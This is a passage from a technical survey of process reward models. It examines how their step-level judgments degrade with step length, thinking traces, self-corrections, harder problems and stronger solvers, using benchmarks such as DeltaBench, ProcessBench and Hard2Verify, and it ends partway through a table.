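Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the PRM's scores over all of DeltaBench, and the PRM flags any section that scores below t. If the PRM scored every section of a thinking trace 0.3 lower than the same content in a short solution, t would also fall by 0.3, and the PRM would flag the same sections as without the shift. A fixed threshold chosen on short solutions would produce far more false alarms. Because all DeltaBench traces share one threshold, the benchmark can show whether a PRM does worse on the longer traces than on the shorter ones, but not whether a threshold chosen on short solutions still works on thinking traces.

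The rule can also make a PRM look worse than it is. If a PRM gives 60% of sections a score of 0.05 and the rest 0.95, the mean is 0.41 and the standard deviation is 0.44. The threshold is below zero, so the PRM flags nothing. Something like this may have happened to the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, which found only 3% of the wrong sections. A second measure, which needs no threshold, is how often the lowest-scoring section in a trace is wrong. This was 32% for the Skywork model, much better than the 13% and 9% for two Llama-based PRMs with higher F1 scores. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B it was 49%.

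All these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones don't seem to have published DeltaBench scores, so the gap between critics and PRMs may well be different now. The results also still don't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

### Longer steps get higher scores

A trace can have more tokens because it has more steps or because each step is longer. PRM scores depend on step length even when the content is the same. *CoLD* lengthened existing reasoning steps without changing their meaning or correctness, either by repeating text or by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a wordier way. The PRM consistently gave the longer versions higher scores.

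This isolates length much better than sorting existing solutions by length does, although it varies the length of each step rather than the number of steps. It also complicates any comparison based on token counts, because wordier steps in long traces could hide a drop caused by the number of steps.

*CoLD* corrects the score of each step like this:

$$r^* = r\,\sigma(b) - c\,\sigma(b) - \alpha\ell$$

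Here r is the original score, ℓ is the step's length in tokens, and α and c are constants. The last term is a plain length penalty. A second network, the bias estimator, produces b, and the sigmoid function σ maps b to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers add random noise to the estimator's input so that it responds to length and wordiness more than meaning.

They train the PRM and the estimator together, with three terms in the loss:

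- One term penalises any correlation between r and step length.
- Another rewards a strong correlation between b and step length.
- The third keeps the product rσ(b) useful for predicting whether the step is correct.

The first two terms of the correction equal (r − c)σ(b), so the estimator's effect depends on the original score. The estimator reduces the advantage of length only if b falls as steps get longer for steps that score above c, and rises for steps that score below c. The training loss rewards a correlation in either direction, so the formula alone doesn't guarantee that this part of the correction works as intended.

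With Llama-3-70B as the solver and 16 candidates per problem, the full method raised average accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks from 57.9% to 61.5%. The average length of the chosen solutions fell from 440 tokens to 258. The length penalty alone raised accuracy only to 58.2%, so most of the gain came from the other parts of the method. With two weaker solvers, the full method raised accuracy by about one percentage point.

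Forcing scores to be independent of length could remove useful information, because very short steps often leave out necessary reasoning, as the *CoLD* paper acknowledges. The results show that wordiness can distort a PRM's choices, but the test solutions were only a few hundred tokens long, so the tests don't show how well the correction works on a trace of 10,000 tokens.

### Puzzles with equally hard steps

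Artificial puzzles can be given more steps without making each step harder. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (Kim, Falet and colleagues, 2025) used ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories. Solving one means applying simple rules in sequence, and each application is called a hop. A five-hop proof can have up to 13 statements. The researchers took correct proofs of one to five hops, reversed half the statements, and had language models label each statement true or false.

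The share of statements labelled correctly hardly changed between one and five hops, but the share of proofs with every label correct fell, as expected if small errors accumulate.

Some of these flat results are not informative, because a method that is close to guessing will look stable at any length. The methods that prompted a model got between 38% and 69% of labels right in the main ProntoQA test, where guessing would get about 50%. Kim and colleagues' method, Veracity Search, stayed above 85%. It searches for the combination of true and false labels that has the highest joint probability with the correct final answer under the language model. But it needs that answer as an input, which a PRM normally doesn't.

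*MPBench* (2025), which covers problems with images, shows the same contrast between single steps and longer decisions. The models' judgments of individual steps depended little on where the error was, and some improved at later steps, but the models got worse at choosing the right reasoning path when the error came later. All the errors were between steps 2 and 10, so the test covers only short chains.

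*AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests models on the actions of AI agents that use tools, but it didn't vary the length of the chain. Its strongest model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, judged 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error only 65.8% of the time. Finding the first error requires judging every step up to it correctly. If Gemini's mistakes were independent, it would judge two steps in a row correctly 67% of the time, and five in a row 36% of the time. So unless first errors nearly always come within the first couple of steps, its mistakes must be concentrated in certain chains.

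### Testing beyond the training length

In two small experiments, researchers trained a checker on problems of limited size and then tested it on larger ones. In the first, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 four-hop proofs, with labels from Veracity Search. The fine-tuned model no longer needed the correct answer. It labelled 95.6% of statements correctly on three-hop proofs and 95.5% on five-hop proofs.

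This design suits the question because the difficulty of each step stays the same while the test chains are longer than any in the fine-tuning data. But they are only one hop longer. With 100 test proofs at each length, the test could also have missed a drop of one or two points, which can matter. If errors are independent, a checker with 95.5% accuracy labels all 13 statements correctly 55% of the time, compared with 42% at 93.5% accuracy.

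The second experiment found a much larger change. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, trained very small transformers to multiply whole numbers step by step and to check each step. The models had between 1 million and 16 million parameters. They trained on numbers of up to 8 digits, and the researchers then tested them on numbers of 9 or 10 digits. Some models gave one verdict per step, while others gave a separate verdict on each small addition or multiplication within it. This is how often they rejected a correct step:

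| Checker | 6–8 digits | 9–10 digits |
|---|---|---|
| 16 million parameters, one verdict | 13.9% | 86.4% |
| 16 million parameters, detailed verdicts | 7.0% | 18.3% |
| 4 million parameters, one verdict | 23.6% | 42.9% |
| 4 million parameters, detailed verdicts | 25.1% | 28.1% |
| 1 million parameters, one verdict | 37.6% | 32.9% |
| 1 million parameters, detailed verdicts | 6.9% | 2.2% |

The largest model with one verdict per step missed only about 1% of wrong steps on both the shorter and the longer numbers, but on the longer numbers it rejected almost every step, right or wrong. Detailed verdicts reduced these false alarms, perhaps because the small calculations stay familiar when the numbers get longer. False alarms did not increase for the smallest models.

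Each checker was given only the current state of the calculation and the proposed next step, so having more steps can't be the direct cause of these failures. The change was in the length of the numbers inside each step. The experiment shows that a checker can fail badly just outside the sizes it trained on, but it doesn't test whether a PRM fails when there are more steps of a familiar size. It's also unclear how far the result applies to a PRM built on a large language model, which has already been trained on a lot of long text before its training as a verifier.

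Theoretical work has not answered this question either. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) analyses how a model can learn to check reasoning step by step, but it assumes that all chains have the same length or stay below a fixed limit.

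## Can process reward models judge the thinking traces of reasoning models?

Thinking traces differ from tidy solutions even on easy problems. How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 3? There are 50 multiples of 2 and 33 multiples of 3, and 16 numbers are in both groups, so the answer is 50 + 33 − 16 = 67. That is a tidy solution. Here is an invented thinking trace for the same question, with two ways of labelling its steps:

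| Step | Text | Label if errors are permanent | Label if the solver can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half of them are even, so 50. And 33 are multiples of 3. | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | So 83 altogether. | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3 | That leaves 17 divisible by neither. | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4 | Wait, 6 is in both groups. I counted the multiples of 6 twice. | Wrong | Correct |
| 5 | There are 16 of those, and 83 − 16 = 67. | Wrong | Correct |
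| 6 | Let me check by counting the rest. 17 numbers leave remainder 1 when divided by 6, and 16 leave remainder 5. That's 33. | Wrong | Correct |
| 7 | 100 − 33 = 67. Same answer. | Wrong | Correct |

The solver makes a mistake, builds on it, notices it, fixes it and then redoes the work another way. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same behavior in real traces, which branch, backtrack and leave ideas unfinished. In one of its examples, the solver estimates a measurement error as 4.33 picofarads, then tries another method and gets 6 picofarads. Both methods are standard, so a verifier can't just mark the first estimate as a mistake.

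Solvers do more of this on harder problems. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) counted words such as "rethink" and "reconsider" in the output of a solver they trained to reason at length. The average rose from 2.5 such words and 2,339 tokens per solution on grade-school problems to 12 words and 12,908 tokens on the AIME, a hard high-school mathematics contest.

### The first-error assumption

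The third column of the table follows the assumption that once a step is wrong, every later step is wrong too. This assumption is the basis for cutting the training loss at the first error, and Lee and colleagues state it explicitly. Under it, four good steps in the trace above would be marked wrong.

A PRM trained with this cut still has to score steps 4 to 7, and even good scores might not help. Suppose the PRM gives the seven steps 0.95, 0.10, 0.10, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95, which is about right if the solver can recover. The minimum is still 0.10, the product is about 0.007, and the mean is 0.69. Only the last score, 0.95, fully reflects the recovery. So someone who wants a PRM to accept repaired chains has to change the aggregation rule as well as the training data. Lee and colleagues' generative PRM may never even reach the correction, because they trained it to stop checking at the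 first error it finds.

Labels from sampled continuations have the opposite problem, because a wrong step usually gets the label "correct" if the completer often corrects the error. When Yang and colleagues had two completers label the same 1,000 long solutions, the labels matched on only 79% of steps, and they matched less often as the solutions got longer.

Their alternative, in the last column of the table, labels a step wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake and correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a sound new approach. Jia and colleagues, whose own method assumes no backtracking, sketch a more formal version. They treat the reasoning so far as a graph in which each result is linked to the results it depends on. The graph contains an error if any result is false or doesn't follow from the results it depends on. The solver can remove the error by changing or deleting that result,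 so a chain that has gone wrong can become correct again.

Yang and colleagues tested how much a PRM loses if its training data stop at the first error. They trained one PRM on all the steps and another on the same solutions cut at the first error, then had each choose among 64 solutions per problem. On 500 MATH problems, the first PRM picked a correct solution for 79.2% and the second for 78.0%. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, they got 7 and 6 right. A third PRM, trained on enough cut solutions to match the first in labelled steps, also reached 79.2% on MATH and got 5 right on the AIME. Cutting solutions therefore discards useful data, but it's not clear that steps after an error add anything to training that more early steps would not.

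### Right answers after wrong steps

Yang and colleagues also tested existing PRMs on two sets of solutions that all reached the right answer. Every step was correct in one set. In the other, the solver had made a mistake and corrected it. This is how often each PRM judged the solution correct:

| PRM | No errors | Corrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
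| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

The solutions with corrections were probably also longer, which could explain some of these large drops, but probably not all of their size. If false alarms were independent, the solutions with corrections would have to be about six times as long to explain each drop. By comparison, Yang and colleagues' solver averaged 7 steps on grade-school problems and 26 on AIME problems, which is less than four times as many.

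Lee and colleagues looked for the same problem in ProcessBench, where humans marked the first error in each chain. About 520 of the 3,400 chains (15.3%) had a wrong step but a right final answer. PRMs did particularly badly at predicting whether the final answer was right on these chains. Increasing the verifier's size from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters improved the ORMs but made the PRMs worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger PRMs may follow the first-error assumption more closely.

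A simpler explanation is that larger PRMs are better at finding errors. All of these chains contain an error, so a PRM that finds it and rejects the chain gets the answer prediction wrong. The same behaviour would earn full credit on ProcessBench's own task, which is to identify the first error.

The scoring also favours lenient verifiers. Every chain in this group has a right answer, so a verifier can only lose points by rejecting one, and accepting them all would give it a perfect F1. The ORMs might score higher because they are lenient, or because they have memorised the answers to well-known problems. To test for memorisation, Lee and colleagues kept the last step of each chain and replaced the earlier steps with steps from other chains. The ORMs' scores fell considerably, and the scores of the larger ORMs fell further.

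So the ORMs' scores did depend on the earlier steps, and the ORMs didn't accept everything. But the control doesn't show that they recognised a recovery, because steps borrowed from another chain would look out of place even to a verifier that had learned nothing about corrections. It's also not obvious how they would have learned to recognise one. For these mathematics experiments, Lee and colleagues trained the ORMs on whether every step was correct, rather than whether the final answer was right, so a chain with a repaired mistake counts as wrong.

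### Should a verifier accept a repaired chain?

A solver can reach the right answer after a wrong step without having recovered, because two mistakes can cancel or the solver can guess. Lee and colleagues' definition includes these cases. Someone checking a proof would want the verifier to reject them, but someone who only wants the right answer from a batch of candidates would want it to accept them.

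A wrong step is still wrong even if a real recovery follows. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* uses a labelling prompt that tells the judge to mark a flawed step incorrect even if the solver later corrects the flaw and reaches the right answer. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' rules, which would also mark step 2 of the invented trace as wrong and step 4 as correct. The disagreement is over the verdict on the whole chain, which depends on what the verdict is used for. In training, for example, a low reward for step 2 seems reasonable, but a low reward for step 4 would teach the solver not to correct itself.

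A PRM that gives low scores to second thoughts may also be responding to a real warning sign. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) analyses 6,000 thinking traces that Qwen3-8B wrote for 60 AIME problems. Traces with wrong answers had more revisions and more late bursts of serious backtracking, even after adjusting for trace length. A little self-correction was normal in successful traces. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) likewise reports that thinking models correct themselves more than other models, but that self-correction isn't among the behaviours most strongly associated with right answers. Backtracking is therefore some evidence that a solver is struggling, but a verifier that relied on it would also penalise good repairs.

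The written trace occasionally doesn't determine the final answer. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 at the start of thinking traces and let the solver continue. On grade-school problems, DeepSeek-R1 models of 8 to 32 billion parameters ended their thinking with a wrong result but gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They corrected the mistake in the trace less than 6% of the time. A PRM that judged every step of these traces perfectly would usually have predicted the wrong outcome. Without inserted mistakes, this mismatch between trace and answer occurred in less than 2% of cases, so it's a minor problem for PRMs in ordinary use.

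### Letting a PRM steer a reasoning model

Yang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues had PRMs judge finished chains. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026), a PRM chooses each step while the solver is still writing. The solver proposes five candidates for the next step, the PRM scores them, and the best one joins the chain. The PRM was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and the solvers were four ordinary mathematics models and three reasoning models. These are the accuracies in percent, first for the solver alone and then with the PRM:

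| Solver | OlympiadBench | MATH500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11 → 18.8 | 36 → 48.0 | 11 → 19.5 |
| Mathstral-7B | 17 → 24.6 | 40 → 54.6 | 11 → 16.2 |
| NuminaMath-7B | 19 → 21.6 | 43 → 52.2 | 10 → 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30 → 36.4 | 66 → 68.8 | 24 → 25.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 24 → 41.5 | 54 → 49.4 | 15 → 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 47 → 46.1 | 72 → 70.0 | 15 → 14.3 |
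| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 51 → 48.4 | 74 → 72.8 | 34 → 29.8 |

All four ordinary models improved on every benchmark, with some relative gains above 70%, as for DeepSeekMath-7B on MinervaMath. The reasoning models got worse in eight of nine cases, with relative drops of up to 14%. DeepSeekMath-7B also went through reinforcement learning, but without a thinking phase, and it still improved, so Dontsov and colleagues suspect that thinking rather than reinforcement learning causes the PRM's difficulty.

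The exception is the DeepSeek-R1 model, which improved from 24% to 41.5% on OlympiadBench, one of the largest gains in the table. Most of the losses are small. On 500 problems, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about two points, so the drops of 1.2 and 2.0 points on MATH500 could easily be due to chance. Eight of the nine changes are negative, which is better evidence than any single change.

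The reasoning models also had less room to improve. Qwen3-8B solved 75% of MATH500 problems in at least one of four independent attempts, compared with 74% in a single attempt. For Mathstral-7B, the figures were 58% and 40%. Choosing step by step can in principle beat both figures, but a PRM has little to choose from when a solver's attempts at a problem nearly always all succeed or all fail. This could explain why Qwen3-8B didn't gain much, though not why it got worse.

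A bigger concern is that the reasoning models' scores without the PRM look too low. In Phan and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B, which is half the size of Qwen3-8B, solved 98.3% of MATH500, and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model solved 95%. Something in Dontsov and colleagues' setup probably lowered their reasoning models' scores, perhaps a limit on output length or a problem with reading the answers. If it was a length limit, the PRM could have lowered accuracy just by choosing wordier steps, which would make more traces hit the limit. The experiment is decent evidence that adding this PRM to a reasoning model doesn't help much, but weaker evidence that the PRM misjudges the reasoning.

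### Is the PRM reacting to formatting?

Dontsov and colleagues then looked for a cause inside the PRM using linear probes, which are simple regressions that predict something from a network's internal activations. They took 12,000 steps from each solver, recorded the PRM's activations at each of its 28 layers, and trained probes to predict the score the PRM would eventually give. They measured success with R², the share of the variation in scores that a probe explains.

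For ordinary models, R² was near zero in the early layers and rose mainly in the second half of the network, but for reasoning models it was already above 0.6 at the second layer. Because early layers mostly carry information about the words and symbols in the text, Dontsov and colleagues conclude that the PRM judges thinking traces by superficial features.

That could be right, but a high early R² could have other causes. Suppose half the steps in thinking traces are plain calculations that score 0.9 on average, the other half are musings that score 0.3 on average, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.2. A probe that could only distinguish calculations from musings would get an R² of 0.69. The later layers might still determine the score differences within each group.

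The split between training and test data could matter too. Thinking traces are long, so 12,000 steps come from fewer traces than they would for an ordinary model. If steps from one trace ended up in both sets, a probe could do well by identifying the problem and predicting roughly the scores that trace had in training.

To find out which features were involved, Dontsov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the PRM. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in this case about 60 out of 32,768. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise. At layer 15, they gave every feature f a preference score,

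$$\text{Score}_f = \frac{\bar a_f^{\,\text{reasoning}}}{\bar a_f^{\,\text{reasoning}} + \bar a_f^{\,\text{ordinary}} + \epsilon}$$

where the two averages are the feature's mean activation per token on each kind of text, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They kept features that scored above 0.7, which means the feature was at least 2.3 times as active on reasoning models' text. Fifty features passed their statistical tests. Ten responded to mathematical content, such as equations or words like "remainder". The other 40 responded to whitespace, punctuation, unusual characters and similar formatting.

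This doesn't establish that the PRM relies on style instead of mathematics, although Dontsov and colleagues take it as direct evidence that it does. They selected the features for being more active on one kind of text than on the other, and the two kinds are formatted differently, so a search like this would probably find formatting features in any language model. When selecting features, they didn't consider whether a feature affects the score. A PRM could represent the whitespace in a trace at layer 15 and ignore it when scoring.

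The validation is also less independent than it sounds, because all 108 pairs of text collections it compares are drawn from the same 21 collections, nine by reasoning models and twelve by ordinary ones. The study used 72 pairs to find the features and the other 36 to confirm them, so confirming a feature mostly means finding it again in the same text.

An intervention would be much more convincing, such as switching off the 40 formatting features to see whether the scores change, or rewriting thinking traces with tidy formatting and the same content. *CoLD* ran an experiment of the second kind, using wordier steps, and the scores changed, so PRMs can clearly be sensitive to style. But we still don't know whether formatting explains these particular losses. Dontsov and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only one PRM.

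### Choosing traces to learn from

PRMs can also select training data. Zou and colleagues started with 59,000 thinking traces and final responses by a Gemini model. Four PRMs each scored all of them, using the mean to aggregate scores, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each PRM's top 1,000. For comparison, they also fine-tuned it on 1,000 random examples and on 1,000 chosen by people. In another run, the largest PRM scored only the final responses.

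| Who or what chose the data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond | Right answers out of 758 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16.7% | 20.0% | 68.4% | 34.8% | 422 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 13.3% | 6.7% | 67.8% | 33.3% | 411 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 13.3% | 13.3% | 71.8% | 37.9% | 442 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 26.7% | 20.0% | 73.2% | 39.4% | 458 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 33.3% | 26.7% | 77.0% | 39.4% | 481 |
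| The same PRM, final responses only | 36.7% | 26.7% | 77.8% | 40.9% | 489 |
| People | 33.3% | 33.3% | 78.8% | 41.4% | 496 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that existing PRMs aren't ready to judge thinking traces, and that they do better on final responses. The table only weakly supports the second claim. Each AIME has 30 problems, so the 3.3-point improvement on AIME 2024 is a single problem. Over all four tests, scoring only the final responses gained eight right answers out of 758. Repeating the fine-tuning with a different random seed could plausibly change the total by that much.

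Whether the first claim holds depends on the PRM. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B did no better than random choice. But the largest PRM, scoring whole traces, gained 59 right answers over random choice and came within 15 of the human selection, so its scores must contain some useful information. The remaining shortfall might come from ranking by mean score rather than from misjudged steps. That ranking probably favours easy problems, where nearly every step looks right, and a model may learn less from those.

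Zou and colleagues also compared the scores that the largest PRM gave to traces by DeepSeek-R1 and by Gemini on the same 1,000 problems. The scores overlapped heavily for thinking traces and separated more clearly for final responses. The overlap on thinking traces would be a failure of the PRM if one model's thinking were known to be much better than the other's. Otherwise, the similar scores might be accurate.

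### Choosing among finished traces

Yang and colleagues built a difficult best-of-N test using a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For each of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, they kept ten of the model's solutions, at most two of them correct, so random choice would get at most six problems right on average. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B got 10 right when steps were split at blank lines and 11 when they were split at words that signal reflection. Skywork-PRM-7B got 9 both ways, and Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B got 9 and 8. These results are probably better than chance, at least for the Qwen PRM, which suggests that its scores still carry some information on thinking traces. This is consistent with the low but not negligible error detection on DeltaBench.

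To be useful, a PRM must beat a majority vote, not just random choice, because a majority vote takes almost no extra computation once the solutions exist. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) finds that a separate PRM gave the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 no improvement over a majority vote. On the 2025 AIME, QwQ-32B scored 76.7% with either method, whether there were 8 solutions to choose from or 64. Yang and colleagues' test ruled out majority voting by design, since at most two out of ten answers were right.

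A newer result is more favourable to PRMs. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tests best-of-N on six solvers, including three Qwen3 models and one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and reports that its PRM had the highest average accuracy of the reward models it compared. Each solution was ranked by the PRM's score for the last step alone, which suits chains that recover from a mistake but doesn't test the PRM's scores for earlier steps.

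## Do they keep working when the problems are harder and the solver is stronger?

PRMs also get worse on harder problems when the solutions stay short and tidy. The first large test of this was ProcessBench. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected 3,400 solutions by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH and two mostly olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise marked the first error in each solution. These are some of the F1 scores, followed by two facts about the solutions:

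| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| 7B PRM trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted to check | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 |
| o1-mini, prompted to check | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |
| Average steps in flawless solutions | 5.1 | 6.0 | 8.7 | 7.4 |
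| Right answers with a wrong step | 3.5% | 18.8% | 32.2% | 51.8% |

Every verifier did worse on the olympiad-level sets than on GSM8K. Skywork-PRM-7B scored 50 points lower, but some of that drop may be due to its threshold, which Zheng and colleagues chose to maximise its GSM8K score and then kept for the harder sets.

The last row suggests why PRMs trained on sampled continuations do badly on hard problems. In Omni-MATH, more than half of the solutions with correct answers contain a wrong step, and continuation labels would count such solutions as successes. The PRM trained on human labels scored about twice as high as the other two PRMs on both olympiad-level sets, but from GSM8K to Omni-MATH it lost about as many points as Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B did.

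The reference labels are also less certain on hard problems. The first three annotators agreed on 67% of the flawed GSM8K solutions but only 48% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones. But o1-mini scored 82.4 on Omni-MATH, so bad labels can't explain most of the PRMs' shortfall.

Length can't explain the lower scores on harder problems either. Most of these verifiers scored lower on Omni-MATH than on OlympiadBench, even though Omni-MATH solutions are shorter. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, report false alarms and missed errors separately for general models prompted to check solutions. Qwen3-8B accepted 96.4% of flawless GSM8K solutions but only 73.4% of flawless Omni-MATH solutions. If false alarms are independent across steps, the extra steps alone would have lowered acceptance only to about 95%, so the false alarm rate per step must have risen almost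 sixfold.

Qwen3-8B located errors about equally well on GSM8K and Omni-MATH. Llama-3.3-70B located 69% of errors on GSM8K but only 29% on Omni-MATH, where it still accepted 88% of flawless solutions. Harder problems can therefore make a verifier too strict or too lenient.

### Olympiad proofs by leading models

The solvers in ProcessBench are weak by current standards. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested verifiers on solutions from stronger models. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempt 80 problems from recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. After removing unsuitable responses, they kept 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total.

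Fifty-two annotators, most with graduate degrees in mathematics or related fields, graded every step. Each solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and another 63 to review. The annotators marked 58% of the steps correct, but only 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

The main measure, balanced F1, is the ProcessBench F1 under another name: the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on flawless solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones. A verifier that accepts everything therefore scores zero. The last column of this table gives balanced F1 for first-error detection, and the other columns come from verdicts on every step:

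| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Flawless solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected | First error, balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 86% | 94% | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% | 88% | 80% | 60.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 98% | 20% | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 90% | 22% | 56% | 78% | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 87% | 28% | 44% | 82% | 32.5 |
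| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 93% | 13% | 67% | 45% | 28.7 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | 80% | 48% | 28% | 82% | 26.0 |

The best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench. ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, which Zou and colleagues designed for the thinking traces of reasoning models, did worse than the ordinary Qwen PRM of the same size. Some general models fell even further than the PRMs, such as Llama-3.3-70B, which dropped from 58.0 on ProcessBench to 2.5.

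Pandit and colleagues describe the PRMs as far below random guessing, which they put at 50, but that baseline is too high for first-error detection. A verifier that accepted a random half of all solutions and named a random step as the first error in the rest would rarely find the right step among nine, so its balanced F1 would be about 10. The Qwen PRMs score well above that, while Skywork-PRM-7B scores 8.4.

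### Harder, but hardly longer

Hard2Verify solutions average 9.3 steps, compared with 7 to 9 in the olympiad-level parts of ProcessBench. The researchers asked the solvers for exam-style proofs, so these are final responses rather than thinking traces. The fall from 78.3 to 37.3 therefore has little to do with the number of steps or with backtracking.

These solutions can be hard to check because every sentence in a proof can look reasonable, and the verifier has to notice what is missing. Two of the mistakes are examples of this. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that a polynomial identity held after showing equality at only one point, which is like concluding that x² and x are always equal because both are 1 when x is 1. Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, one of the better open verifiers, accepted both steps.

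The two benchmarks differ in more than problem difficulty. About 78% of the Hard2Verify solutions answer open-ended questions, such as requests for a proof, compared with 10% in ProcessBench. Hard2Verify's grading is also strict about justification, so a PRM that learned a looser standard would lose points for that alone. We can't determine from these results how much each difference affected the scores.

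Some separate evidence about solver strength comes from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which each served as both solver and verifier. All three caught errors most easily in the solutions of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver. Gemini's errors were the hardest to catch. This comparison is fairer than one between benchmarks because the solvers worked on the same problems. It is still imperfect because a weaker solver also makes mistakes on easier problems, where a verifier should find them more easily.

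### Too lenient and too strict

The weaker general models fail on Hard2Verify by accepting almost every step. GPT-4.1 accepted 98% of correct steps and 86% of wrong ones. False alarms accumulating over long chains would cause the opposite problem, too many rejections.

The PRMs both accept wrong steps and reject correct work. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B accepted 78% of wrong steps and rejected 44% of flawless solutions. It flagged about 10% of correct steps as wrong, which is enough to reject many flawless nine-step solutions. If these false alarms were independent across steps, the model would accept about one in 65,000 flawless 100-step solutions.

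The figures for flawless solutions are imprecise. Pandit and colleagues used 100 of the solutions to choose a threshold for each PRM, and the percentages for the four PRMs in the table fit a test on just 100 solutions, 18 of them flawless, so the 56% would be 10 out of 18. But the low balanced F1 comes mostly from failing to locate errors. Even if Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B accepted 80% of flawless solutions, its balanced F1 would rise only to about 42. Choosing thresholds on Hard2Verify probably helped the PRMs, since a developer would usually have to choose them on easier data.

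The share of wrong steps caught makes the PRMs look worse than they are. The annotators marked a step wrong if it built on an earlier mistake, so a flawed solution has about five wrong steps on average. A PRM that found every first error but accepted every later step would catch only 20% of the wrong steps. A better measure is how often the PRM identifies the first error, which Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B did in 28% of flawed solutions. In another 50%, it rejected the solution but flagged a different step first. That may be good enough for discarding flawed solutions, but not for showing a solver where it went wrong.

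Newer results on Hard2Verify show the same leniency in small open models. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B with thinking switched on accepted 79% of flawless solutions but located only 18% of first errors. A majority vote over eight attempts raised these figures to 92% and 19%. Voting removed many false alarms but few misses, which suggests that the model overlooks the same errors each time.

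FARE-20B, a generative verifier fine-tuned on 2.5 million examples, reached a balanced F1 of 41.5. Zhou and colleagues raised that to 51.1 by adjusting the model's internal activations to control how strict it was. Progress also looks slow for PRMs that output scores directly, even on ProcessBench, the easier benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, from early 2025, still had the best overall ProcessBench score in the September 2026 comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*.

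A high ProcessBench score may not make a verifier useful on hard problems either. In *RedStar*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used o1-mini to filter training data for a reasoning model. They extracted a compact solution from each long chain of reasoning, kept those with right answers, then removed any in which o1-mini found an error. The trained model averaged 51.5% on five mathematics tests, against 52.9% without the filter. A looser filter gave 52.7%.

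Xu and colleagues report that o1-mini struggled to find errors in solutions to the harder problems. The accuracy figures are only weak evidence of this, because the strict filter also removed training data, and solutions that reach the right answer may be useful for training even if one of their steps is wrong.

### From mathematics to code

PRMs might also have to judge subjects they never trained on. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, a study by Meituan and Peking University presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, trained one PRM on mathematics and another on programming problems. Both started from Qwen2.5-72B. Each PRM then chose among several attempts at programming tasks. These are the averages over four code benchmarks, in percent:

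| Solver | One attempt | Majority vote | Mathematics PRM | Code PRM |
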